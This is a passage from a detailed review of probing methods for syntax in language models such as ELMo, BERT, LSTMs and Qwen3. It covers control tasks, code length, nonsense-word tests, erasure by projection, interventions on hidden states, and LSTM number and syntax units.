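After training on all 16 examples, both probes might classify new subjects perfectly. The code for model B is still twice as long, because its probe needed more examples to learn the pattern. A second version of the method directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, and Voita and Titov found that the two versions give largely the same results.

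They applied both versions to Hewitt and Liang's task, using an MLP with two layers of 1,000 neurons. Layer 0 in the table is ELMo's word vectors, and the code lengths come from the online code.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real tags | Accuracy: random tags | Kilobits: real tags | Kilobits: random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

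At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on the random tags. Vectors at this layer don't depend on context, so they can't distinguish "rust" the noun from "rust" the verb, but the random tag for "rust" is always the same. Even so, the random tags took nearly twice as many bits to encode. The version of the code that counts the probe's weights also removes neurons the probe doesn't need. At layer 0 it left 33 and 49 neurons in the probe's two layers for the real tags, and 214 and 137 for the random ones. When Voita and Titov varied the probe's size and depth, comparing accuracies at layer 0 gave the wrong result in eight of ten settings, while comparing code lengths never did. Researchers who use code lengths therefore don't have to search for a selective probe first.

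Code lengths also separate trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. Voita and Titov replaced ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random matrices and trained probes to identify the grammatical relation between two given words. Accuracy was 90.3 percent for the untrained network and 94.0 percent for ELMo's first contextual layer, while the code lengths were 106 and 74 kilobits. For the word vectors alone, the code length was 175 kilobits. The random layer therefore produced about two thirds of the trained layer's saving, merely by mixing in information about other words in the sentence. Only the remaining third could reflect something ELMo learned about using context.

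A short code shows that the labels follow some simple pattern in the hidden states. The pattern need not be syntax, because the probe may learn the labels just as easily from word identity or distance.

### Nonsense words

People can parse sentences whose words mean nothing to them, and many linguists treat grammatical form as distinct from meaning. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) tested whether probes detect form independently of meaning. They replaced the regular nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in an English treebank's test sentences with invented words that look English and have the right endings for their places. The correct parse tree stayed the same. They named these sentences after Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky".

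Two probes were trained on ordinary sentences, using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. The structural probe fits distances in a transformed space to distances in the syntax tree. The perceptron probe learns the same kind of transformation but is trained directly to predict the tree's links.

Every model's score fell on the nonsense sentences. The share of links the perceptron probe recovered fell by an average of 15.4 points. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell scored the structural probe by the rank correlation between predicted and true distances, and compared it with a baseline that ignores the words and outputs the most typical tree for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037 and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from linking each word to the next.

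The baselines do so well because few simplified trees are possible. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees if one ignores the direction and label of the links, and some are much more common than others. Including directions and the annotation scheme's 36 labels would raise the number to more than a billion.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that existing probes rely partly on word meaning and that nobody should cite them as evidence about syntax. They don't conclude that the models lack syntax. Training on ordinary sentences rewards a probe for using meaning, since "mouse" is a likely subject of "eat" wherever it appears in the sentence. Such a probe may fail on nonsense sentences even if the hidden states contain the syntax tree. A fairer test would also train the probe on nonsense, but they had too few invented words for that. The drop in performance might also occur because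 the models had probably seen few of these words in training, and their hidden states may be poorer for unfamiliar words in general.

One result is evidence that the syntax lies in the models rather than in the probe. On nonsense sentences, the perceptron probe still recovered 20.4 percentage points more links from BERT than from a baseline that combined fixed word vectors with information about each word's position. The probe can't have memorised anything about the nonsense words, because they were absent from its training data.

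### Distance, depth and nearby nouns

In English, many words depend on a close neighbour, so a probe can recover many links by preferring short ones. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) examined how much probes rely on this preference in Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and BERT-large. They used the structural probe and its extension, the polar probe, which also predicts the direction and type of each link. They trained both probes on natural text, then tested them on 80,000 artificial sentences that varied distance, depth and the nouns near the verb.

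Adding adverbs, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", separates the subject from the verb without adding another noun. A distance of three words lowered accuracy on the subject–verb link by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy also fell with depth in the tree. In natural text, links ten levels down were about as hard to recover with a probe as from the untransformed hidden states.

The polar probe had a more basic failure on sentences with a single prepositional phrase, such as "The keys to the cabinet are big". It tended to link both nouns to the verb, and wrong parses outnumbered correct ones. The failure was somewhat milder in BERT, which can use the words on both sides. The probe did worse when the two nouns had the same number, as in "The key to the cabinet", than when they differed. Agreement errors show the opposite pattern, since people and models tend to choose the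 wrong verb form when the nouns differ in number. The probe seems to attach the verb to whichever nearby noun could be its subject. This weakens Hewitt's demonstration with BERT, because the intervening nouns there differed from the subject in number, which is the easier case for a probe.

The probes still recovered far more links than the raw hidden states or a baseline built on distance alone. Surprisal, a measure of how improbable a word is under the model, made almost no difference. Diego-Simón and colleagues infer that probes should cope better with nonsensical sentences than with long or deep ones. This seems to conflict with the results on nonsense words, but both findings can be right, because improbable words in a real text, unlike invented ones, still have meanings that the model has learned.

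The source of the errors is unclear. Diego-Simón and colleagues point out that most links in the training text are between neighbouring words, which biases the probe. The models may also arrange syntax in a way that no linear transformation can capture, or may themselves not fully represent it.

In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) trained structural probes on five models, from BERT-base to the 6-billion-weight GPT-J, and scored each grammatical relation separately. In all five, accuracy fell steeply as the distance between linked words grew over the first few words, then levelled off. How common a relation was explained less of the probes' accuracy than one might expect. Links between a verb and an adverbial clause, as in "the cookies burned because I forgot them", are about as common in the corpus as links between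 a verb and a passive auxiliary, but the probes recovered them far less often.

Distance and the variety of a relation's head words (the words that other words attach to) predicted most of the differences between relations. Vigneaux and colleagues measured variety by the similarity of the head words' vectors, and the probe did worse when these words were more varied. A fully abstract representation of "subject" should work equally well for any verb, so this looks like a limit on how abstract the syntax is. Vigneaux and colleagues could not reproduce their results on a version of RoBERTa trained on sentences with scrambled word order, so the patterns evidently depend on what a model learns from normal word order.

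### Which kind of tree

The annotation scheme that supplies the trees also affects how well a probe does. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2020) compared two schemes on the same sentences. Universal Dependencies (UD) links content words such as nouns and main verbs directly to each other, while in Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) function words such as prepositions and auxiliaries often stand between them.

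Kulmizev and colleagues fitted the structural probe to BERT and ELMo in 13 languages, once with UD trees and once with SUD trees. Averaged over languages, UD fitted BERT better by 3 percentage points at layer 7 and by 4 in a weighted average of all layers. In Italian and Japanese, UD's advantage exceeded ten points in the layers where the probe worked best. In Basque and Turkish, and to a lesser extent Finnish, SUD fitted better in some layers. These languages often use word endings where English uses prepositions, so the two schemes give them trees of similar height.

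The preference for UD may come from the probe, which handles flat trees better, rather than from BERT representing syntax in the UD manner. SUD trees are taller, with an average height of 5.91 compared with 4.20 for UD, and UD's advantage was larger in languages whose trees gained more height from the switch to SUD (a correlation of 0.82). Diego-Simón and colleagues later found that depth lowers the structural probe's accuracy.

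Kulmizev and colleagues checked whether SUD trees are simply harder to learn. They trained full parsers on top of BERT, adjusting BERT's own weights too, and these got 89.9 percent of links right for UD and 89.6 for SUD, a difference small enough to be chance. SUD is therefore not harder for every system. But it could still be harder for the structural probe, which, unlike a full parser, is restricted to squared distances. Repeating the comparison with a probe of a different design, such as one built like an attention head, would help to show whether the structural probe's design favors UD.

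### Predicting hidden states from syntax

Ordinary probes can't compare the importance of two properties. If one probe finds parts of speech with 95 percent accuracy and another finds grammatical relations with 70, the tasks may just differ in difficulty. And when one property largely determines the other, as a word does its part of speech, probes can succeed on both although the model encodes only one. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, turn the procedure round. Their encoding probe is a linear regression that starts from a description of each word and predicts the model's hidden state. Its error is the unexplained variance,

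UV = (sum of squared errors) / (total sum of squares) = 1 − *R*²,

so 0 would be a perfect reconstruction. Shen and colleagues fit the regression with all the features, then leave out one group and fit it again. If UV rises, that group contributed something that the others couldn't replace.

The two directions of probing can give different results. Shen and colleagues trained a speech model to identify speakers. In its top layers, an ordinary probe could recognise speech sounds better than chance, but leaving the sounds out of the encoding probe made almost no difference to how well it predicted the hidden states. The hidden states contained information about speech sounds, but it accounted for a negligible part of their variation.

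For BERT and several speech models, the paper compared syntactic features with fixed word vectors. Removing the syntactic features raised UV even though the word vectors were still present, and removing the word vectors raised it more. The paper concludes that the models encode syntactic information beyond what the words alone can explain.

The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment supports it less firmly than it seems to. The syntactic features included the word's position and the number of words in the sentence. BERT receives positions as part of its input, so removing them would probably raise UV even if BERT had learned no grammar. The word vectors also represent the words imperfectly. A linear classifier could predict only 62.8 percent of parts of speech from them, although the word alone usually determines its part of speech. Part-of-speech labels may therefore have helped the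 regression partly by supplying information about the words that it couldn't get from the vectors.

The ranking of words above syntax is uncertain too, because the word vectors had 100 dimensions and larger groups of features tend to explain more. When Shen and colleagues cut the word vectors to 25 dimensions in a speech model, the vectors kept only about 57 percent of their contribution.

### What survives the controls

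| Control | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random tags | That the probe is powerful enough to memorise the labels | Whether a powerful probe did memorise them |
| Code length | That success took a large probe or many examples | Whether the easy pattern is syntax |
| Untrained network | That the words and random mixing are enough | Correlates of syntax that the model learned |
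| Nonsense words | That the probe needs familiar words | Whether a drop comes from the probe or from unfamiliar input |
| Artificial sentences | That distance, depth or a nearby noun explains success | Whether an error comes from the probe or the model |
| Encoding probe | That the other listed features explain everything | Features that nobody listed |

Claims about parts of speech have the weakest support, because a word's identity gives a probe most of the answer. The evidence for tree structure in BERT is better. BERT's lead of 20.4 points over the baseline on nonsense sentences can't come from memorised words, or from position alone, since the baseline also had each word's position. But Hall Maudslay and Cotterell didn't run an untrained BERT on the same sentences. A random layer gave ELMo's word vectors a large boost in Voita and Titov's experiment, so part of BERT's lead might also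 come from mixing word vectors, which doesn't require training.

The controls are less helpful when a probe fails. If a probe attaches "are" to "cabinet" but the model reliably prefers "are" to "is", the model has probably kept track of "keys" in some way that the probe missed. Probe accuracy and grammatical performance could also rise together without any special connection, because a generally better model may have hidden states that suit every kind of probe and may also do better on grammatical tests. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) therefore used a control probe, meant to capture the general quality of the hidden states, alongside three kinds of syntactic probe. The accuracy of the syntactic probes did not explain how well the models did on targeted tests of grammar.

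## Whether the model uses what the probe finds

A hidden state can contain a property that nothing later in the network depends on. Suppose a hidden state has two neurons, and each has the value +1 when the subject is plural and −1 when it is singular. A probe has learned the weights (1, 0), so it reads only the first neuron. The output layer reads only the second neuron, *b*, and prefers "are" to "is" with probability

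p(are) = 1 / (1 + e^(−4*b*)).

The table shows what happens to a plural subject under different interventions.

| Intervention | Probe's answer | p(are) |
|---|---|---|
| None | plural | 0.98 |
| First neuron set to 0 | none | 0.98 |
| First neuron set to −1 | singular | 0.98 |
| Second neuron set to 0 | plural | 0.50 |
| Second neuron set to −1 | plural | 0.02 |

The model doesn't use the copy of grammatical number that the probe reads. Tests using random tags, code lengths and nonsense words couldn't reveal this, because the first neuron does encode number and the probe does extract it. Only the interventions show that the model chooses its verb forms using information from somewhere else.

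### Properties that training did not require

Real networks also hold information that their task doesn't require. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. They selected the 69,652 pairs from a standard training set of 392,702 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense never varies in these pairs, it can't help a model choose among the three answers. They built similar sets in which every subject, or every object, was singular. For comparison, they trained the same models on random samples of equal size.

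Probes then had to classify new sentences in which the property did vary. The table gives their percentage accuracy for an LSTM that averages its hidden states over the sentence; guessing would give 50%.

| Property | Pretrained word vectors: varied in training | Pretrained word vectors: constant in training | Random word vectors: varied in training | Random word vectors: constant in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
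| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Holding the property constant barely changed probe accuracy. Starting from random word vectors lowered it substantially, so most of the decodable information had come from the pretrained vectors. A model that adds up its word vectors and ignores their order did about as well on tense (82.2 percent with tense held constant). The probes couldn't succeed by memorising particular verbs or nouns, because the target words in the test sentences were absent from their training data, but they could still have picked up clues from other words, such as "these" or "yesterday".

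Ravichander and colleagues isolated this effect with an artificial task, in which models compared two strings of letters and had to say whether both began with the same letter. They inserted the letter *c* at random into half the strings, where it had no bearing on the answer. Probes could still tell whether a string contained a *c*, though less accurately when the network had fewer neurons. A network with spare capacity apparently tends to keep information it doesn't need.

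The language experiment has two weaknesses. The automatic procedure for identifying tense and number agreed with an earlier set of labels only 88 to 89 percent of the time, so the properties meant to stay constant probably varied in some pairs. Number may also help a model work out which noun goes with which verb, even if it never distinguishes the answers directly. Neither weakness affects the artificial task. But a language model needs number to predict verbs, so it is more likely to use the number information in its hidden states. Showing that it does would require changing that information in the hidden states.

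### Nudging a hidden state towards the right number

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, made such a change in the LSTM that Gulordava and her colleagues had trained to predict the next word. In sentences where this model later chose the wrong verb, probes already had trouble reading the number at the subject, before any attractor had appeared. The researchers therefore paused the model just after the subject and applied a number probe. They then moved the state slightly in the direction that would reduce the probe's error. For a logistic probe with the usual loss, the new state is

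*h*′ = *h* + η(*y* − *p*)*w*,

where *p* is the probability the probe assigns to "plural", *y* is 1 if the subject is plural and 0 if it is singular, *w* is the probe's weight vector, and η sets the size of the step (here 0.5). Suppose *w* = (1, 1) and the probe gives a plural subject only a 0.30 chance of being plural. The change adds 0.35 to each neuron, and the probe's estimate rises to 0.46. After adjusting both layers in this way, the researchers let the LSTM read the rest of the sentence normally.

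The model's accuracy on subject-verb agreement rose from 78.1 to 85.4 percent on ordinary sentences, and from 70.7 to 75.6 percent on grammatical sentences made of randomly chosen words. Both test sets are small. The first gain amounts to three more correct verbs out of 41. The second is better supported, at 18 more out of 369.

The gain means that the model's later steps responded to the probe's direction as its content predicts, which is close to Harding's test for misrepresentation. It doesn't mean that the model became better at grammar, because the researchers supplied the correct grammatical number themselves. Few disturbances would make a network choose the right verb more often, whereas almost any can make it worse. The change also persisted, as probes on unedited parts of the LSTM became more accurate later in the sentence.

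Giulianelli and colleagues don't report a comparison with equally large nudges in random directions, which would have shown how much of the gain depends on this particular direction. Even so, their experiment is better evidence that the model uses what the probe finds than any probe accuracy could be.

### Erasing a property by repeated projection

Instead of correcting a property, researchers can remove it and see what the model loses. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this in BERT with iterative nullspace projection, the method that Lovering and Pavlick applied for a single round. The algorithm trains a linear classifier for the property and takes its weight vector *w*. It then subtracts from every hidden state the part that lies along *w*:

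*h*′ = *h* − (*w*·*h* / *w*·*w*) *w*.

That classifier can no longer predict the property, but a new one might. So the algorithm trains another classifier on the altered states, removes its direction too, and repeats this until a new classifier is barely more accurate than always guessing the most common label. For a property with *k* labels, the classifier has *k* weight vectors, so each round can remove up to *k* directions.

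In the network with two copies of number, the first round might remove only the idle neuron and leave the verb unaffected. The second round would remove the other neuron, and the model would lose its ability to choose between "is" and "are". Repeating the removal makes it more likely to reach the copy the model uses. But a drop in performance then shows only that the model uses at least one of the removed directions, which may not be the one the original probe found.

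Removing many directions may also damage a model regardless of what they contain, so Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions as a control. The table gives their results for the last layer of BERT, as the percentage of hidden words the model guessed correctly from context. Before any removal, BERT guessed 57.0 percent correctly on the text for the first three properties and 57.7 on the text for the others.

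| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after random removal | Word accuracy after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 71.2 | 820 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 78.3 | 675 | 24.7 | 6.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 84.4 | 240 | 54.6 | 33.3 |
| Named-entity label | 90.7 | 95 | 56.9 | 48.4 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5 | 35 | 57.5 | 56.9 |
| End of a phrase | 83.2 | 52 | 57.3 | 56.2 |

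BERT's hidden states have only 768 dimensions, and the procedure for erasing dependency labels removed all of them (the count of removed directions can exceed 768 because directions from different rounds overlap). In the control, removing random directions lowered performance by exactly as much, so the first row is not evidence that BERT uses dependency labels. But for the 12 parts of speech, erasure lowered performance by about 21 points more than random removal did.

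The errors were also the kind expected from a model that can no longer predict which part of speech belongs in a gap. After the researchers erased information about the 12 parts of speech, BERT's accuracy fell from 82 to 17 percent on determiners such as "the" and from 78 to 4 percent on conjunctions, but only from 43 to 34 percent on nouns. In the examples they inspected, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "a" with "final".

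Probes predicted phrase boundaries about as accurately as parts of speech, but erasing the boundary information hardly affected word prediction. When BERT's input included the words it had to predict, erasing it raised accuracy slightly. Across all six properties in that setting, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and how much erasure hurt word prediction was about 0.09. Six properties are too few to establish that there is no relation, but the phrase boundaries show that high probe accuracy at a layer doesn't guarantee that erasing the property there will affect the output.

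### Erasing grammatical number from BERT

Word prediction is a broad measure, since many words don't depend on any particular grammatical property. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) chose a task that requires the property being studied. They masked the verb in Wikipedia sentences from the 2016 agreement collection and checked whether BERT gave the correct form a higher probability than the incorrect one. BERT does well on this task, so it must be using number in some form, and the experiment could focus on finding which form it uses.

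Lasri and colleagues applied repeated projection at each of BERT's 12 layers, with separate probes for nouns, visible verbs and masked verbs, and another set trained on a mixture of them. They conclude that BERT relies on a linear encoding of grammatical number to choose the verb, so in this case linear probes found something the model uses.

The probes were misleading about how BERT encodes grammatical number. A linear probe trained on nouns and verbs together removed nearly all the uncertainty about number, as if the two shared one code, but the erasure experiments indicate that BERT uses a separate subspace for each. Both results are possible if, for example, nouns store their number in neuron 1 and verbs store theirs in neuron 2, with the other neuron at zero. A probe with weights (1, 1) then classifies every word correctly, even though no part of the network has to compute that sum.

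Erasing a property at different layers also helps to trace its route through the model. If removing number from the noun at some layer worsens the model's choice of verb form, the information has not yet fully reached the verb's position. Once it has, the same removal should have little effect. Tracking number this way, Lasri and colleagues locate the transfer from noun to verb between layers 3 and 8, and find that most of it passes through other words in the sentence. Probes alone could not have found this route, because number was almost perfectly decodable from nouns at every layer.

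### When erasure removes too much

An erasure method that removes information until no classifier can predict grammatical number may have to remove more than number. Suppose that in some dataset, plural subjects have present-tense verbs and singular subjects have past-tense verbs, each 75 percent of the time. A classifier that knows only the tense can then guess the number with 75 percent accuracy. To reduce this to chance, the method has to damage the representation of tense as well. If the model then makes mistakes, they may be due to the lost tense information.

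The problem is more serious for parts of speech at BERT's last layer. If the model can still predict that a masked word is "the", anyone can read the part of speech off the prediction. A hidden state that reveals nothing about parts of speech therefore can't support accurate word prediction, so the damage at the last layer was almost bound to happen, whether or not BERT worked out the part of speech to predict the word. The random control doesn't help, because random directions have no special connection with the predicted word.

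Elazar and colleagues tried to check for excess damage by giving the correct labels back to the model and retraining its output layer. With the 12 parts of speech restored, accuracy on hidden words rose to 66.5 percent, above the intact model's 57.0 percent. They take the recovery as a sign that the erasure was selective. But the correct label is a strong clue to a hidden word, and the intact model was never given it. The label could therefore make up for other information that the erasure destroyed.

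Erasing a property from an earlier layer is a fairer test, because later layers still process the result before the model predicts a word. For hidden words, erasing the 12 parts of speech did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read them accurately only towards the last layers. When the words were visible, probes could read their parts of speech with over 80 percent accuracy at every layer, but erasure did the most harm at layer 11. The layer where a property is easiest to read is therefore a poor guide to the layer where it matters most. This is a further problem for the attempt to assign levels of grammar to BERT's layers by probing.

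### When erasure removes too little

Repeated projection stops when linear classifiers fail to read a property, but the property may still be present. In the network that marks a plural subject by giving two neurons the same sign, no linear classifier can read grammatical number even before any projection. The algorithm would stop immediately, as if it had removed number, but the next layer would still recover it perfectly by multiplying the two values.

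BERT seems able to recover erased information too. When Elazar and colleagues left the words visible and erased part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. When they hid the word and erased its part of speech at layer 2, probes on later layers scored between 33 and 42 percent, little better than the 32 percent from always guessing the most common label. Later layers could probably use the visible word to work out its usual part of speech again.

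A backup can make something the model uses look idle. Change the output layer of the two-copy network so that it reads both neurons, *a* and *b*:

p(are) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(*a* + *b*))).

| Intervention on a plural subject | Preferred verb | p(are) |
|---|---|---|
| None | are | 0.98 |
| First neuron set to 0 | are | 0.88 |
| First neuron set to −1 | none | 0.50 |
| Both neurons set to 0 | none | 0.50 |

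Removing the first neuron leaves the model's accuracy at 100 percent, just as it did when that neuron was idle. Here the model does use the neuron, but the other copy is enough to pick the right verb. Recording the model's output probabilities would reveal the difference, as would reversing the neuron's value instead of deleting it. In some networks, such as those where an intermediate layer turns every positive sum into the same signal, removing one copy would leave even the probabilities unchanged. The effect would then appear only after removing both copies or giving them conflicting values.

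The timing of an intervention matters for a similar reason. Removing phrase boundaries had no clear effect at BERT's last layer, but for hidden words it did more harm in the middle layers. The model may have used the boundaries only there. The way a model encodes information can also change, so a direction that matters at one word may be irrelevant a few words later. Giulianelli and colleagues found that number probes trained at the subject worked poorly on the words that followed, even though the LSTM still had to retain the number.

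Ravichander and colleagues suggest that if a model keeps its accuracy while researchers suppress a property, the property isn't needed. That follows only if the researchers suppressed every copy of the property, whatever its form. Otherwise, the result shows only that the model can stay accurate without the copy they suppressed.

### Probe scores and grammatical performance in 32 models

If probes find the syntax that models use, one might expect the models with higher probe scores to be better at grammar. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* tested this on 32 open models with up to 8 billion weights. The study used three probes for dependency trees: the structural probe, an orthogonal version that only rotates and rescales the hidden states, and a head-word probe that predicts which word each word depends on. It compared each model's probe score on the grammatical sentences of BLiMP with its accuracy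 on the minimal pairs, by fitting a straight line:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × probe score.

| Probe | Slope β₁, all of BLiMP | p-value | Adjusted *R*² | Slope β₁, subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 | −0.108 |
| Orthogonal | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 | −0.119 |
| Head-word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 | −0.205 |

Adjusted *R*² is the share of the differences in accuracy that the probe score explains, reduced to account for the fit expected by chance, so it can be negative. None of the three explains more than 5 percent. For agreement, where a model most obviously has to link the verb to its subject, the slopes are even slightly negative, though far from significant.

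Only one of the 13 grammatical phenomena in BLiMP, anaphor agreement (choices such as "himself" or "herself"), had a significant relation with any of the syntactic probes. The structural probe explained 27 percent of the differences in anaphor agreement, and the orthogonal probe explained 36 percent. A control probe that had learned only the similarity of word vectors predicted accuracy on irregular verb forms, so an isolated success of this kind may mean little.

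The study also compared the structural probe's results with the model's preferences on individual sentences from four difficult sets. They matched if the probe recovered the link that decides the minimal pair, such as the one between subject and verb, and the model preferred the grammatical sentence, or if both failed. In three of the four sets, they matched only 40 to 60 percent of the time for most models. By comparison, two unrelated tests that each succeed 70 percent of the time would match 58 percent of the time.

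These results are good evidence against using a parse-tree probe to rank models by their grammar, but they don't quite rule out a relation. With 32 models, the figures for the structural probe are compatible with any slope between about −0.04 and 0.30. The models' overall accuracies also differ by only about ten points, which makes any relation harder to detect.

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* argues that because probe scores don't predict performance, the causal question of whether models use the probed representations doesn't arise. This goes too far, since all 32 models might rely on the directions that the probes find and still differ in grammatical performance because of what later layers do with them. Conversely, better models might encode the probed information more clearly without using it, and probe scores would then predict performance. Comparing models therefore can't show whether each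 one uses the representations, which has to be tested by intervening on each model.

### Verbs like "promise"

In "John told Mary to leave", Mary leaves, but in "John promised Mary to leave", John does. Linguists call the first pattern object control and the second subject control. A model that always picked the nearest noun would get the first sentence right and the second wrong. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) compared probes with model answers on 48 such sentences in English, Chinese and German, half of each kind. In its most striking result, Qwen3-14B Instruct, an open model with 14 billion weights, chose the right paraphrase of a subject-control sentence in 58.3 percent of cases, while the best probe was correct in all of them.

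Lu and colleagues conclude that the model encodes who leaves but fails to use this information in its answer. Their other measurements for the same model and the same kind of sentence are less consistent.

| Measurement on the 24 subject-control sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase choice | 0.583 |
| Question answering | 0.792 |
| Contrastive scoring | 0.500 |
| Choice of option, averaged over both orders | 0.938 |
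| Choice of label, averaged over both orders | 0.958 |
| Best probe | 1.000 |
| Probe at the same layer, on main verbs absent from its training data | 0.889 |

The test had only 24 sentences, so an accuracy of 0.583 means 14 correct answers. When the researchers averaged over both orders of the options, the model's accuracy rose above the probe's accuracy on unfamiliar verbs. Qwen3-14B can evidently use the information in its answers when asked in some ways, so the large gap may be due more to the test's format than to the model not using the representation. Lu and colleagues rule out option order as the explanation, but based on a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B Instruct, whose accuracy stayed near 50 percent after the correction.

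The probe also had two advantages over the model. Its reported score is the best of 200 probes, one for each pairing of 40 layers with five combinations of input positions. If 200 independent probes guessed at random on 48 sentences, the best would typically get about 70 percent right. Probes on neighbouring layers are far from independent, so the real advantage is smaller, but selecting the best score still partly explains why the probe ranks above the model's behaviour. The probe's task was also easier. The answer is always the first person mentioned in subject-control sentences and the second in the others, so the probe only had to distinguish two classes of verb, while the model had to name the right person.

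Intervening on the hidden states comes closer to testing use. In Qwen3-0.6B Instruct, the researchers pushed these states along the probe's direction, with strengths from −5 to 5, and none of the relevant wrong answers became right. They infer that the output doesn't depend on this direction. But the subject-control probe for this model lost at least 30 points of accuracy on unfamiliar main verbs, so the direction may have represented particular verbs rather than control.

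Copying whole hidden states from one sentence into another did change the answers. At layer 26, states from correctly answered sentences corrected errors 37 percentage points more often than states from wrongly answered ones. The probe worked best at layer 16, so the information that affects this model's answer seems to become usable about ten layers after the probe can read it most easily.

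## Whether the parts are separate, in neurons, subspaces or subnetworks

A model may use a representation of grammatical number that is mixed with tense or other features, so evidence that the model uses the representation is not evidence of a separate number module. Showing that the module is separate requires a double dissociation, which researchers have looked for in neurons, directions, weights and layers.

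### Two number units in an LSTM

The best-known case of single neurons with a grammatical function comes from a two-layer LSTM, with 650 neurons per layer, that Gulordava and colleagues trained on Wikipedia text. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) set each neuron to zero in turn and tested the model's choice of verb on sentences built from templates. Only two of the 1,300 neurons, when zeroed, consistently reduced accuracy to around chance on the hardest sentences. One mattered for singular subjects and the other for plural ones, so the researchers call them the singular unit and the plural unit.

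The table shows accuracy in percent. A dash means that accuracy fell by less than 10 percent.

| Sentence | Intact model | Singular unit ablated | Plural unit ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy greets | 100 | – | – |
| the boys greet | 100 | – | – |
| the boy near the car greets | 99.2 | – | – |
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | 54.2 | – |
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0 | – | 48.0 |
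| the boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | – | 78.3 |
| the boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2 | 54.0 | – |
| the boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2 | – | 63.7 |

This is a double dissociation between singular and plural agreement over a distance. The tests covered only agreement, so they can't show whether number is separate from tense or anything else.

The two units also don't hold all the model's information about number, since the model still handles sentences like "the boys greet" when either one is ablated. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear probe on the rest of the network and could still decode the subject's number for several words, until the second noun appeared and the probe's output switched to that noun's number. They identified ten more neurons that behave this way. Ablating those ten reduced performance on the easy sentences significantly more than ablating random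 sets of ten. The LSTM therefore has a short-range store for the number of the latest noun and a long-range store for the number of the subject. When the model chose the wrong verb, the long-range units almost always had the right number, and the researchers suspect that the short-range units had overridden them.

### How the gates protect the subject's number

Every LSTM neuron has a memory cell, whose value *C* changes with each word according to

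*C*ₜ = *f*ₜ*C*ₜ₋₁ + *i*ₜ*C̃*ₜ.

Here *C̃* is a new value computed from the current word and the previous hidden state. The forget gate *f* and the input gate *i* lie between 0 and 1. The cell keeps its old value when *f* = 1 and *i* = 0, and takes the new one when *f* = 0 and *i* = 1. An output gate *o* then controls how much of the cell the rest of the network receives, according to *h*ₜ = *o*ₜ tanh(*C*ₜ).

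The next table shows the values of an idealised singular unit as the network reads "the boy near the cars". The numbers are invented, but the real unit behaves much like this and also encodes a singular subject as a negative value.

| Word | Forget gate *f* | Input gate *i* | New value *C̃* | Cell *C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boy | 0 | 1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| near | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.9 |
| the | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
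| cars | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.9 |

At "cars", the input gate is closed, so the value 0.8 does not replace the record of "boy". The output gate then opens, and the unit sends tanh(−0.9), about −0.72, to the output layer. The unit's weights to singular verb forms are negative, so the product is positive and raises the probability of "greets".

For this to work, something has to keep the gates in position until the verb. Lakretz and colleagues looked for neurons that track sentence structure by training a linear regression to predict how many phrases are still open at each word. The regression explained 85 percent of the variance, and a few neurons had unusually large weights. One of these, the syntax unit, becomes more active from the subject to the verb and drops abruptly afterwards, even when another clause intervenes. Its connections to the forget gates of the two number units are far more positive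 than the other connections to those gates (8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the mean), and its connections to their input gates are far more negative (16.2 and 7.2 below). While the syntax unit is active, it therefore makes the number units tend to keep their stored values instead of updating them at new nouns.

This evidence goes well beyond a probe. The regression only identified candidates, and the researchers then examined the neuron's activity and its connections. Ablating the whole group of syntax units also harmed agreement across an intervening noun, compared with ablating 1,000 random groups of the same size. But this means the syntax units and the number units are not independent. They do different jobs in one circuit, and damaging the syntax units impairs the number units. Lakretz and colleagues didn't test whether the network still tracks open phrases without its number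 units.

### Units for 67 constructions

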